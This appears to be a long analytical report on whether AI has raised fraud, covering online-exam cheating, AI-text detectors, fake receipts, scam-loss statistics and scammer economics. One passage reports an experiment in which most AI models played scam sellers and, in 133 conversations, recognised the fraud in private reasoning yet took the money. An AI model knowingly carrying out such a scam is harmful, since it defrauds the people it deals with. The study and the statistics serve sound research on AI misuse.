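These numbers shouldn't be applied to the whole university, because the course normally attracts about 30 students and Serrano suspected that many of the additional ones had enrolled for the take-home exams. A drop in scores also doesn't prove that a particular student cheated, since an exam with unlimited time is easier than one in a hall. But no earlier class had averaged below 65, so the low marks on the final suggest that many students had relied on the chatbot all term and learned little. The extra enrolment also suggests that an easy opportunity to cheat may attract people who are looking for one. Experiments that assign participants at random can't show this effect.

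In July 2026, the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) held its entrance exam online for the first time, with a private company's AI software monitoring the candidates. Between 2021 and 2025, 3.5 per cent of applicants had answered at least 100 of the 120 questions correctly. In 2026, 16.3 per cent did, according to UNAM's *Recomendación de la Comisión Técnica* (2026). If the applicants were as able as before, about 13 in every 100 scored at least 100 but wouldn't have done so in an exam hall.

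UNAM recorded 3,248 rule breaches, which El Financiero's *Así hicieron trampa en el examen de ingreso a la UNAM* (2026) sorts into 14 types. The university's technical commission recommended an in-person control exam for everyone who had been offered a place and for others whose scores would have earned one in recent years. The commission stressed that the recommendation did not presume misconduct by any individual. *A top Mexican university used AI to prevent exam cheating* (Torres, 2026) describes a candidate who had travelled 400 kilometres for each of three failed attempts, then passed from home and had that result thrown into doubt.

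Candidates in both exams had capable AI, but they were also at home, where they could consult notes, friends or hired experts. Cheating had already risen without chatbots when exams moved online in 2020. UNAM's figures therefore measure the combined effect of weaker supervision and capable AI, and can't isolate AI's contribution. For an institution deciding whether to accept unsupervised claims, the combined effect may be more useful.

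### Detectors and false accusations

Universities first tried to detect AI text with software that estimates how likely it is that a model wrote a passage, mainly from how predictable the wording is. The software gives examiners a probability but no source they can check, which causes trouble when most students are honest.

Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. In a batch of 1,000 essays of which 120 are AI-written, it flags 96 correctly and 44 wrongly, so nearly a third of the flags are wrong. If only 20 essays are AI-written, it flags 16 correctly and 49 wrongly. Curtis explains in *Detecting plagiarism of AI-generated text in student assessments* that Australian universities have to show that misconduct is more likely than not. A flag alone would not meet that standard in the second batch, where only about a quarter of the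 flagged essays are AI-written.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the second batch would contain about 10 wrong flags instead of 49. Even that rate would produce many wrong flags across a whole university. Vanderbilt University switched off the detector from the software company Turnitin in 2023 after calculating that, at 1 per cent, 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before could have been wrongly flagged.

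Detectors also wrongly flag some groups more than others. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61 per cent of a set of English essays by non-native speakers, but few essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have improved since then, but so have "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to get past them. Lee, Pope and Miles heard of students who were falsely accused of using AI and then started running their own writing through it to avoid another accusation. In the British poll, fear of being accused of cheating was among the most common reasons students gave for using AI less, although fewer gave it than in 2025.

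We have little evidence that detectors deter students from copying from AI. The 2024 round of the Australian survey covered six universities, and students copied from AI at similar rates at the two that used detectors and the four that didn't. Six universities are too few to show whether detectors work, and those with the most copying may have been the first to buy them, which could hide a deterrent effect.

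Without reliable detection software, universities depend on what students tell them. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 British universities and found growing reliance on signed declarations, admissions and vivas, in which students have to explain their work aloud. It also found fewer safeguards for the accused than student unions might expect. Vivas provide good evidence by testing whether students understand their essays, but they also penalise nervous students who wrote every word.

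### The slow return of supervision

Supervised exams work better than detectors because they prevent delegation rather than trying to recognise it afterwards, but universities have been slow to bring them back. Phil Newton, a neuroscientist at Swansea University, asked every British university for information in 2024 and found that 78 per cent set remote online exams, while only 10 per cent had any online supervision. About 70 per cent planned to continue with online assessment. In a report for the think tank Policy Exchange, Newton calls for an immediate end to unsupervised online exams (covered in China by 凤凰网, *高校AI作弊泛滥成灾！线上考试形同虚设，学位含金量大跳水*, 2026).

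Timed exams have two drawbacks besides cost. Chirikov warns that they can test only a narrow set of skills and can't replace a long piece of research or programming. Exam halls are also becoming less secure. An expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) described as "the tip of the iceberg" a New Zealand case involving smart glasses, which can show a wearer an AI system's answers.

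The detection lag for coursework has passed four years, even though the remedy was obvious from the start. The delay resembles the one over employers' wage forms in the refund-theft case, where the authorities also knew what would work long before they adopted it. UNAM moved much faster, announcing a return to in-person testing by early September, within about two months of its online exam. It could compare the new scores with five years of old ones, and the applicants who had missed a place were vocal about the results.

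### AI-made expense receipts

In March 2025, OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT that could write legible text, which made it useful for faking receipts as well as coursework. Within days people were posting convincing pictures of bills for restaurant meals that never happened, with creases and wine stains. Forging a receipt had never been very hard, since websites sold editable templates and anyone with photo-editing software could change a date or a total. The image generator removed the small amount of skill and time this took.

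The most quoted statistic comes from AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses and told the Financial Times in October 2025 that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14 per cent of the fraudulent documents submitted that September, compared with none a year earlier. A share of detected fakes can't show whether expense fraud increased, though many readers took the figure as evidence of a surge.

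AI's share of fake receipts does not show whether fraud has grown. Suppose a company catches 1,000 fake receipts one year, all made with templates or editing software, and another 1,000 the next year, of which 140 are AI-made. AI's share has risen from zero to 14 per cent, but the number caught has not changed. If the company had caught only 860 in the first year, the same second-year figures would mean that detected fraud had grown by 16 per cent (140 ÷ 860). AI's share could also be 14 per cent if the total had fallen. The spam figures had the same problem, as AI came to write half of all spam messages while spam's share of email stayed level.

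The previous year's zero also depends on what the software could detect. Software that can't recognise AI images will find none until that ability is added, and then it will find some within the first month. But the true share may be higher than 14 per cent, because the software would still miss the best fakes.

Other figures from the industry have similar gaps. Ramp, which provides company cards, said its new software had flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days, but the rate of fraud can't be calculated without the total value of the invoices it checked. In a 2025 survey by the software company SAP, nearly 70 per cent of finance chiefs believed that their employees were trying to use AI to falsify expenses, and about 10 per cent were certain that it had happened at their company. As with the teenagers' views of their classmates, far more people suspected cheating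 than knew of it. All these companies sell products meant to address the problem they describe.

Nobody publishes the independent count of expense fraud across employers that would settle the matter. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about cases they have investigated. Expense fraud featured in 14 per cent of the cases in its 2020 report, 11 per cent in 2022 and 13 per cent in 2024. These figures are shares of all workplace fraud and predate the image generator, so they are at most a baseline.

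A simpler reason to doubt that fake receipts have transformed expense fraud is that much of this fraud needs no forged document. An employee can submit a genuine receipt for a family dinner and call it a client meeting, or add miles to a journey that requires no receipt. American tax rules don't require receipts for most business expenses under $75, and many employers use the same threshold.

### Damage photographs and refund requests

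Insurers increasingly settle small claims from photographs, without inspecting the damage in person. Allianz reported in 2024 that British cases of "shallowfakes", its term for photos and documents altered with ordinary editing apps, had risen by 300 per cent between 2021–22 and 2022–23. Most of that increase came before image generators could produce convincing pictures. Allianz didn't publish the number of cases it started from, so the total may still be small even after quadrupling.

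The Association of British Insurers publishes an annual industry total for detected fraud. It counted 107,000 fraudulent claims worth £1.2 billion in 2019, 72,600 worth £1.1 billion in 2022, and 98,400 worth £1.16 billion in 2024. The number of claims fell 8 per cent between 2019 and 2024, though someone who looked only at the figures from 2022 onwards would see a 36 per cent rise and might attribute it to AI. The total value hardly changed. The average detected fraud shrank from about £15,000 in 2022 to £12,000 in 2024, which would fit a growing number of small claims with doctored photos, but would fit equally well with insurers checking small claims more thoroughly.

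These counts include only what insurers noticed, so they omit fakes good enough to pass. They rule out a large number of clumsy fakes up to the end of 2024, but they predate the much better image tools that have appeared since.

Online shops face the same weakness when they refund customers who send a picture of a broken item, without asking them to return it. In late 2025 the fraud-detection company Forter estimated that the use of AI-doctored images in refund claims had risen by more than 15 per cent since the start of the year. WIRED described a case in which a Chinese customer claimed that a delivery of live crabs had arrived dead and sent the seller videos. The number of males and females differed between the videos, and one crab had nine legs. Police concluded that the videos were fabricated and detained the buyer for eight days.

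American retailers' fraud totals are too unstable to show whether such cases add up to much. The National Retail Federation and its partners put fraud at 10.4 per cent of the value of returned goods in 2022 and 13.7 per cent in 2023. For 2024 the analytics firm Appriss Retail, working with Deloitte, estimated about 15 per cent. The federation's 2025 report, with a different partner, estimated 9 per cent of returns. The surveys used different methods, so the latest drop is unlikely to mean that return fraud fell by two fifths in the year that convincing fake photos became free. Most of the fraud they count is also of older kinds, such as sending back worn clothes, stolen goods or a brick in place of the product.

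### Checking the source of a document

Companies have responded to fake images partly by examining images more closely. Some AI companies attach signed data, known as Content Credentials, that identifies a picture as AI-made, but a screenshot removes it. Invisible watermarks in the pixels survive more editing, but only some tools add them, so a picture with neither mark may still be AI-made. Insurers can also search online for earlier copies of a picture, or require claimants to take photos inside the insurer's own app, which records the time and place and blocks uploads from the phone's gallery. Like AI-text detectors, image checks produce false alarms, and an honest claimant who only brightened a dark photo may have to explain the edit.

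The other response is to stop relying on documents that the claimant supplies. Airlines, hotels and taxi apps can send itemised receipts straight to the employer's expense system, and a company card produces a bank record of the merchant, date and amount. This is third-party reporting, as in the tax system, and it makes a forged receipt useless however realistic it looks. A shop can ask for the broken item back, which costs postage but means that a doctored photograph is no longer enough to support a claim. For large claims, an insurer can send an assessor or pay the repair garage directly.

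These checks can't verify every claim. Cash purchases leave no bank record, and the owner may be the only witness to a phone being dropped in a lake. A card record shows that an employee spent $80 in a restaurant, but not who was at the table.

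## Scams on consumers since chatbots became common

Most predictions of a surge in fraud concern professional criminals who deceive consumers. These predictions are easier to test than claims about fraud involving coursework or receipts, because two US agencies have added up reported scam losses every year since well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

### Deloitte's $40 billion and Experian's "tipping point"

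In a widely quoted 2024 forecast, Deloitte, a consulting firm that advises banks on fraud and risk, predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Its stated growth rate of 32 per cent a year would produce about $37 billion. Deloitte's staff took the 26 types of fraud that the FBI's internet crime centre tracks and scored each for its exposure to generative AI. They then assumed growth rates for the different types under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios, drawing on past trends and their specialists' judgment.

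Deloitte's $40 billion is a forecast of total reported losses to internet crime, including frauds that involve no AI. Its starting figure of $12.3 billion is almost everything that people reported losing to internet crime in 2023, so the FBI's yearly totals are the right test. Growth of 32 per cent a year implies $16.2 billion in 2024 and $21.4 billion in 2025. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion, so the forecast has been nearly exact so far. Reaching $40 billion would now take growth of 38 per cent in both 2026 and 2027. At the 2025 growth rate, losses would reach about $33 billion by 2027.

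This accuracy is weak evidence about AI's effect, because reported losses had already grown by 36 per cent a year between 2018 and 2023. A forecaster could have predicted about $43 billion for 2027 by extending that trend, without considering chatbots.

Deloitte's estimate for email fraud is a better test of its reasoning about AI. Deloitte singled out business email compromise as a fraud that AI would let criminals commit on a larger scale. It estimated that losses could reach $11.5 billion by 2027 in an extreme scenario where criminals adopted AI aggressively. Reported losses rose from about $2.7 billion in 2022 to $3.05 billion in 2025, or 4 per cent a year, and would have to almost double in each of the next two years to reach $11.5 billion. Missing that figure wouldn't refute Deloitte's main forecast, but losses from email fraud have grown much more slowly than the total.

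Experian (2026), a credit bureau that also sells fraud-detection software, predicted that fraud would reach a "tipping point" in 2026 but gave no figure for losses. The tipping point concerns AI agents that shop for customers, which retailers struggle to tell apart from criminals' bots. Experian expects the problem to "spark major conversations and decisions around liability, regulation" and the role of such agents, a prediction that enough public debate would fulfil even if fraud fell.

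The same announcement reports that nearly 60 per cent of companies had higher fraud losses in 2025 than in 2024. That share doesn't measure how much losses rose, and many companies would report an increase even if total losses stayed level. Experian estimates that its products saved clients $19 billion in 2025. Its interest in selling them is a reason to want a number that outsiders can check, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

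In *Revisiting 2025’s biggest fraud predictions*, Experian's fraud-detection business NeuroID reviewed Experian's five predictions for 2025. It graded three of them "Nailed it", "On trend" and "Spot on". Another was that viral "financial hacks" on social media would lead to large-scale fraud. NeuroID found no such wave but graded the prediction "Too early to call", although the year was over. The remaining prediction was that criminals who groom victims for fake investments would seek faster payoffs. NeuroID reported that these scams still took weeks or months, and gave the prediction no grade.

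### Reported losses before and after ChatGPT

The table's figures for 2019 to 2022 come from the FBI, those for 2023 from the National Law Review, those for 2024 from the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*, and those for 2025 from CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. The last column comes mainly from the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), and its 2020 figure is calculated from the growth rate in that report.

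| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change on the year before | Complaints to the FBI | Losses reported to the FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.5bn | +30% | 467,000 | |
| 2020 | $4.2bn | +20% | 792,000 | about $3bn |
| 2021 | $6.9bn | +64% | 847,000 | over $6bn |
| 2022 | $10.3bn | +49% | 801,000 | nearly $9bn |
| 2023 | $12.5bn | +22% | 880,000 | over $10bn |
| 2024 | $16.6bn | +33% | 860,000 | $12.5bn |
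| 2025 | $20.9bn | +26% | 1,009,000 | $15.9bn |

Losses reported to the FBI and the FTC both grew more slowly after ChatGPT's release than before it. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 43 per cent a year from 2019 to 2022 and by 27 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Those reported to the FTC grew by roughly 70 per cent a year from 2020 to 2022 and by about 21 per cent a year after that.

In dollars, however, the FBI's total rose more after 2022, by $10.6 billion in three years compared with $6.8 billion in the three years to 2022. News reports of record losses are therefore correct, but losses that grow at a steady percentage set a new record every year.

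The earlier period may be an unfair baseline because it includes the pandemic and a boom in cryptocurrency. From 2018 to 2020, losses reported to the FBI grew by about 25 per cent a year. At that rate, losses would have risen from their 2022 level to about $20 billion in 2025, slightly less than the actual figure. So growth since ChatGPT has been either much slower than before or about the same, depending on the baseline. Neither comparison shows a surge, but AI may still have increased losses, since growth might have been slower without it.

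The agreement between the two series is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI's centre. The FTC series' growth rate for 2025 is also approximate. The totals in the table imply 27 per cent, but the FTC puts the increase at about 25 per cent.

No comparable series exists for attempted scams. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 58 per cent of American adults said they received suspected scams every day, according to Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026). Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 adults, put the share at 41 per cent for 2025. The two figures aren't evidence of an increase, because the polls asked different questions and the first explicitly included online advertisements.

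Gallup's survey shows that scam attempts rarely succeed. If 41 per cent of adults each received just one attempt a day, there would be about 38 billion attempts a year. Gallup estimates that scammers took money from 15.1 million people in 2025, or one victim for every 2,500 attempts. The true success rate must be lower, since many people receive several attempts a day.

### Cryptocurrency, payments and reporting habits

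Cryptocurrency fraud accounts for much of the growth in losses both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Losses rose by more than $3 billion between 2021 and 2022, which the FBI attributed to reports of cryptocurrency investment fraud having nearly tripled, according to KSL's *FBI says $10B lost to online fraud in 2022*. Almost all of that happened before the release. In the typical scheme, a criminal befriends someone online, persuades them to buy cryptocurrency and directs them to a fake trading site that displays invented profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the criminal demands made-up taxes and fees.

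Losses reported to the FBI in complaints that mention cryptocurrency rose 66 per cent in 2024, to $9.3 billion. That increase of about $3.7 billion from 2023 accounted for nine tenths of the rise in all reported losses. All other losses grew by only about 6 per cent.

The pattern changed in 2025, when losses grew faster outside cryptocurrency than within it. Losses involving cryptocurrency rose by 22 per cent to $11.4 billion, while all other losses rose by about 31 per cent, from $7.3 billion to $9.5 billion. Losses to scammers impersonating government officials nearly doubled, from $406 million to $798 million, according to the FBI. Losses to fake technical support rose by more than 40 per cent, and losses to romance scams by 38 per cent. All three frauds require the criminal to hold a conversation, and AI should save the most labour in frauds of this kind.

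One year of broader growth is weak evidence that AI had an effect. Other explanations also fit, such as a few large criminal groups moving into these frauds, and the same types of fraud had sometimes grown quickly before chatbots existed. But the figures are roughly what we would expect if AI were starting to raise losses.

Payment methods affect how easily criminals can cash out. A bank can sometimes stop a transfer, but nobody can recall a cryptocurrency payment once the network has confirmed it. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen money before criminals move it on. In 2024 it saved 66 per cent of the $848 million it pursued, according to the FBI. In 2025 it pursued $1.16 billion and saved 58 per cent, or $679 million, equivalent to about 3 per cent of all losses reported that year.

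Changes in reporting can also look like changes in fraud. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26 per cent from 2024 to 2025, because the number of complaints rose by 17 per cent and the average loss per complaint by 7 per cent. More people may have lost money, or more victims may have learned where to complain. The number of complaints is also a poor measure of the number of victims, because people report failed attempts too. In 2024, for instance, 59,271 complaints about fake road-toll messages involved total losses of only $129,624.

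The FTC's figures for 2024 are hard to interpret for the same reason. The number of reports stayed level, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. Gerut (2026), in *Consumers lost $12.5 billion to fraud last year*, takes steady reports and rising losses as a sign that scams had become more effective. They may have, but the same figures would appear if people had stopped reporting scams that didn't fool them. Complaints about robocalls fell much faster than the calls themselves, so it is plausible that people grew tired of reporting. The average loss also fell by about 11 per cent, because total losses rose by 25 per cent while the number of people reporting a loss rose by 41 per cent.

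Surveys avoid the reporting problem but don't yet provide comparable figures from year to year. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) cites a survey in which 33 per cent of American adults had experienced a scam in 2024, with unrefunded losses of at least $42.7 billion. Gallup found that 6 per cent had lost money to one in 2025, for a total of $68 billion. The surveys defined scams and losses differently, so the apparent four-fifths fall in victims and 59 per cent rise in losses don't show a trend. Gallup's total also depends heavily on a few large reported losses, since its average loss of $5,578 is 11 times its median of $500.

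### British bank losses

British banks have not recorded a similar rise, although criminals who target Britain can use the same AI systems. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, publishes yearly losses to authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. These losses were £456 million in 2019, peaked at £583 million in 2021, then fell to £485 million in 2022, £460 million in 2023 and £451 million in 2024. Between 2022 and 2024 they fell by 7 per cent, while losses reported to the FBI rose by 61 per cent.

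British banks have had a growing incentive to stop these payments. Many began voluntarily reimbursing victims in 2019, and since October 2024 the rules have required them to refund most victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. The receiving bank therefore loses money if it opens accounts for fraudsters, which gives it a reason to make the stolen money harder to collect. Few American victims who authorise a transfer themselves have a comparable right to a refund.

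The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the British series may miss money that victims first move to their own cryptocurrency accounts. British fraud also seems to have increased since then. Push payment losses were 12 per cent higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which includes fraud that victims never reported, estimated 4.2 million incidents in the year to March 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before. In many of those incidents, criminals misused cards or bank accounts and may never have spoken to the victim.

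Britain's record up to 2024 makes it hard to argue that widely available AI is enough by itself to raise fraud losses. But AI could still have had an effect that was offset by tougher measures by banks.

### How often victims notice AI

The FBI began to track AI in its report for 2025. It counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2.2 per cent of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3 per cent of total losses. The AI figures in the breakdown below are from the report, as published by PPC Land, an advertising news site.

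| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6bn | $632m | 7% |
| Employment | $363m | almost $13m | 4% |
| Romance and confidence | $929m | $19m | 2% |
| Personal data breach | $1.3bn | $19m | 1% |
| Technical and customer support | $2.1bn | $19m | 1% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0bn | $30m | 1% |
| All types | $20.9bn | $893m | 4% |

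On the FBI's count, AI accounts for at most about a fifth of the increase in reported losses in 2025. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million and there were no such losses in 2024, reported losses would still have grown by 20 per cent without them, instead of 26 per cent.

About 12 per cent of the scams that people described to Gallup's interviewers included AI or a deepfake (a realistic fake video, image or voice), more than five times the share in complaints to the FBI. Much of the difference is probably because Gallup asked every victim about AI, while the FBI counted only those who brought it up themselves. Only about one in ten respondents described a scam in their household, so the 12 per cent represents roughly 60 people and has a margin of error of at least three points.

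Both figures could be much too low because victims can't tell from a fluent message whether a person or a program wrote it. AI might also have translated the messages, chosen the target or built the fake website. The FBI acknowledges that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, and Gallup gives a similar warning.

Victims can also report AI when the scammer used none. A person reading from a script over a bad connection can sound like a machine. People may also find it less embarrassing to have fallen for a deepfake than for an ordinary lie, especially if they have read about deepfakes in the news. Other frauds claim to sell AI. The FTC has taken action against companies that exaggerated how much money customers could make with their AI products. Someone who lost their savings to a fake "AI trading robot" would naturally mention AI to the FBI, even if a human did all the talking.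 Since investment fraud makes up 71 per cent of the losses in complaints that mention AI, such cases could considerably affect the total.

As with spam and fake receipts, even a perfect count of scams that used AI wouldn't show how many happened because of it. A scammer who used to send photographs stolen from a model's website and now sends AI-generated ones may find the same number of victims.

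Estimates that adjust for underreporting still miss cases where victims complained without noticing AI. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts losses to AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. That is the FBI's figure of $893 million multiplied by 7.1 to allow for victims who never complained. The same factor turns the FBI's total of $20.9 billion into $148 billion. The announcement says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but the FBI's total already includes the AI-related complaints.

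### What a conversation costs a scammer

Scammers could send emails with little effort, but talking to the people who replied still took a lot of work. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, used this fact in *Why do Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria?* (2012) to explain why so many scam emails told an absurd story about a Nigerian fortune that most people recognised as a fraud.

Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts an exchange that may take hours of someone's time. Most people who reply eventually become suspicious and stop, and the scammer earns nothing from them. An implausible story puts these people off at the start. Those who still reply are unusually likely to pay, so the scammer spends less time on people who won't.

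Let p be the share of repliers who will eventually pay, G the scammer's net gain from each of them, and C the cost of a conversation that leads nowhere. Answering every reply is profitable only if

p ÷ (1 − p) > C ÷ G

To see what happens when C falls, suppose a scammer can send a million people either a plausible or an implausible email. Each victim who pays brings in $2,000 after costs. A wasted conversation costs $40 if a person holds it and 10 cents if an AI system does.

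| | Plausible email | Implausible email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 300 |
| People who eventually pay | 60 | 30 |
| Result with human labour | loss of $277,600 | profit of $49,200 |
| Result with AI labour | profit of $119,006 | profit of $59,973 |

The implausible email is more profitable for a scammer who relies on human labour, but with AI the plausible one earns twice as much. Switching to the plausible email doubles the number of victims and increases the number of conversations 33-fold. Most of the scammer's gain from AI comes from this switch, because AI would raise the profit from the implausible email by only about a fifth. The example assumes that the scammer can collect from twice as many people, which may be difficult if accounts for receiving the money are scarce.

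Herley's argument implies that cheap AI labour should also make small thefts worthwhile. A scammer who has to chat with dozens of people to steal $50 from one of them would lose money at $40 a conversation but could profit at 10 cents. If AI labour were already driving the rise in losses, we might expect small scams to multiply first. The official figures instead show growth mainly in large losses, and the FTC attributes the trend largely to those of $100,000 or more. Losses to sellers who never deliver and buyers who never pay, most of them fairly small, fell by 36 per cent in 2025, according to the FBI.

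Official figures miss most small scams. Gallup found that victims reported 3 per cent of scams under $125 to the FTC or federal law enforcement, compared with 20 per cent of those that cost $2,000 or more. A large increase in $50 thefts could therefore affect millions of people and barely change the FBI's total.

In a November 2026 experiment described in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current AI models play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which the buyer pays a delivery fee for free furniture that never arrives. The same model played the buyer. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with the buyer paying in advance, usually within three or four turns. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment, while the seller asked for $70, or $35 as a first instalment.

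The 61 per cent payment rate can't be applied to people. The buyers were AI models that were told to want the furniture and knew they were in a simulation. Squire also varied how wary the buyers were, and real shoppers differ in wariness at least as much. When buyers wanted evidence of the seller's identity before paying, 21 per cent of the conversations that went ahead ended in payment, compared with around 90 per cent for less wary buyers.

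The cost figure is more informative because it would stay low even if real people paid far less often. If each conversation cost about 1.5 cents and only one in 1,000 led to a payment, the AI would cost $15 per payment, still well below the fee. The scammer would also need marketplace accounts that moderators don't delete and a way to collect the money, and the experiment included neither.

Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. Grok 4.7 refused every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed that the buyer did not have to pay until delivery. In 133 conversations, models recognised the scam in their private reasoning and took the money anyway. Scammers can choose the most willing model, so the average compliance rate matters less than the fact that several capable models comply.

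An earlier study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), found that text models gave would-be fraudsters little practical help beyond what they could find on the web. That seems to conflict with Squire's results, but the study measured advice to a human criminal about romance scams, impersonating executives and identity theft, whereas Squire's models did the criminal's work themselves. An experienced gang needs little advice but has to pay people to do that work.

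How much a gang saves by using AI depends on what it now spends on workers. Squire cites a United Nations estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams, many from compounds in Southeast Asia. These workers earn little or nothing, but the gangs still have to house, feed and guard them. Replacing them with software would save less than replacing employees on ordinary wages, though software would let smaller gangs run the same scams without a compound.

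There is less evidence on how well AI deceives real people. Mai and colleagues cite a study in which AI-written phishing emails fooled 11 per cent of older volunteers. This shows that such emails work, but not that AI made them more effective, because there is no comparison with human-written ones.

### Hacking reports from late 2026

The strongest signs of a recent surge come from hacking. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Investigators suspect that AI was involved in many of the October cases.

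The scam figures show no increase this steep and sudden, but they can't be compared directly with breach reports. A hacker's AI agent can probe software thousands of times without persuading anyone, whereas a scammer needs a person to believe a story and send money. Breach reports also count organisations that someone broke into, whether or not anybody lost money, and a single flaw in widely used software can produce hundreds of reports in a week.

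Hacking also accounts for a small part of reported losses. In 2024 the FBI attributed $13.7 billion to fraud and $1.57 billion to what it calls cyber threats. About 193,000 of the 263,455 complaints in the second category concerned phishing or faked sender details rather than hacking. Reported losses to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, were only $32 million in 2025. That figure leaves out most of the cost to businesses, such as lost work and repairs, and many victims never tell the FBI what they paid. But even if reported ransomware losses had been ten times as high, the year's total reported losses would have risen by less than 2 per cent.

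A wave of breaches can still lead to more everyday fraud later. Stolen names, account details and identity numbers help criminals impersonate a bank convincingly or file a claim in someone else's name. The thieves who stole tax refunds relied on such data, and some phone scammers now use it to choose their victims. Any scams resulting from the autumn 2026 breaches would appear mostly in the 2027 loss figures, which the FBI and the FTC will publish in 2028.

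## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table sets the cases side by side. "Unknown" marks a cell for which there is no usable figure.

| Case | What became cheaper or easier | Attempts | Losses | Detection lag | Prediction at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | Reaching 1,000 people: from $250–$1,000 by post to $0.03 | From 8 to over 100 per 100 ordinary emails, 2001–2003 | Earlier level unknown; later about $200m a year | About 7 years, judged by volume | Too high (the end of email) and too low (solved by 2006) |
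| Robocalls | Placing 1,000 calls: from $50–$250 to about $3 | Unknown before 2015; down 10%, 2019–2025 | Early rise unknown; phone scams up about 27% in the year to mid-2025 | About 9 years or more; not over by mid-2025 | Too high |
| Stolen tax refunds | Filing without a forged wage form; saving unknown | Rise unknown; $30bn in 2013, about $6bn in 2018 | Rise unknown; $5.8bn in 2013, under $0.4bn in 2018 | 1–3 years from the first estimate, plus an unknown period before it | Too high, by 5% to 100% |
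| Pandemic unemployment claims | Claiming without an employer's confirmation; saving unknown | Unknown | $100bn–$135bn in three years; earlier level unknown | About 10 months | Untestable (a warning with no figure) |
| Tax preparers and software | Effort and know-how; saving unknown | Studies disagree | $585 more lost tax per return in the newest study; none in some others | Unknown | None to test |
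| Coursework | An essay: from hours or a fee to about a minute | Share of students who cheat level until 2025 | No money at stake | Over 4 years; not over | Too high for the number of cheats until 2025; untestable for the amount of cheating |
| Fake receipts and damage photos | Skill and time to forge; saving unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Untestable |
| Consumer scams since 2022 | Writing and conversation; share of full cost unknown | Unknown | Reported to the FBI: up 103%, 2022–2025 | Not over in the US | On target so far, but no test of AI's effect |

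Much of the variation in detection lags comes from how many organisations had to act. Mexico's national university could order a supervised exam without anyone else's agreement, and did so within about two months. Robocalls have the longest lag, and they pass through thousands of phone companies, some of which earn money from them. With refund theft, unemployment claims and coursework, people knew an effective remedy early, and much of the lag was spent waiting for someone to adopt it.

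Only three of the main predictions included both a figure and a date: First Orion's for scam calls, the tax inspector general's for stolen refunds and Deloitte's for internet crime. The first two were too high, and Deloitte's has matched a trend that predates chatbots. Three forecasts are too few for a base rate. The largest losses came in the unemployment case, where the warning included no figure.

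### Rough elasticities

Spam is the only case with a price before and after and a count of messages. The method it undercut was post. At 120 billion messages a day, spammers sent about 44 trillion messages in 2008. Nobody counts the world's advertising mail, so assume it came to between 100 billion and 300 billion items a year. With volumes in billions, the two extremes for the elasticity of attempts are

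ln(44,000 ÷ 300) ÷ ln(0.03 ÷ 1,000) = 4.99 ÷ −10.41 = −0.48

ln(44,000 ÷ 100) ÷ ln(0.03 ÷ 250) = 6.09 ÷ −9.03 = −0.67

Each halving of the price therefore multiplied messages by about 1.4 to 1.6. This result doesn't depend much on the assumed volume of mail, since tripling it would change the elasticity by only about 0.1. A bigger problem is that most advertising mail is honest, so the starting figure measures bulk advertising in general rather than fraud.

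For consumer scams we have losses but no count of attempts. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Growth at 25 per cent a year, the rate from 2018 to 2020, would have taken them to $20.1 billion anyway. How far AI had cut the full cost of running a scam by 2025 is a guess, so take 10 per cent and 50 per cent as limits:

ln(20.9 ÷ 20.1) ÷ ln(0.9) = 0.039 ÷ −0.105 = −0.37

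ln(20.9 ÷ 20.1) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.039 ÷ −0.693 = −0.06

Without the adjustment for the earlier trend, the same figures give estimates from −1.0 to −6.7. With the faster growth of 2019 to 2022 as the trend, the estimate changes sign, and cheaper deception appears to have reduced losses. The estimate depends far more on the choice of trend than on anything known about AI.

| Case | Elasticity of attempts | Elasticity of losses |
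|---|---|---|
| Email spam | −0.5 to −0.7 | Cannot be calculated |
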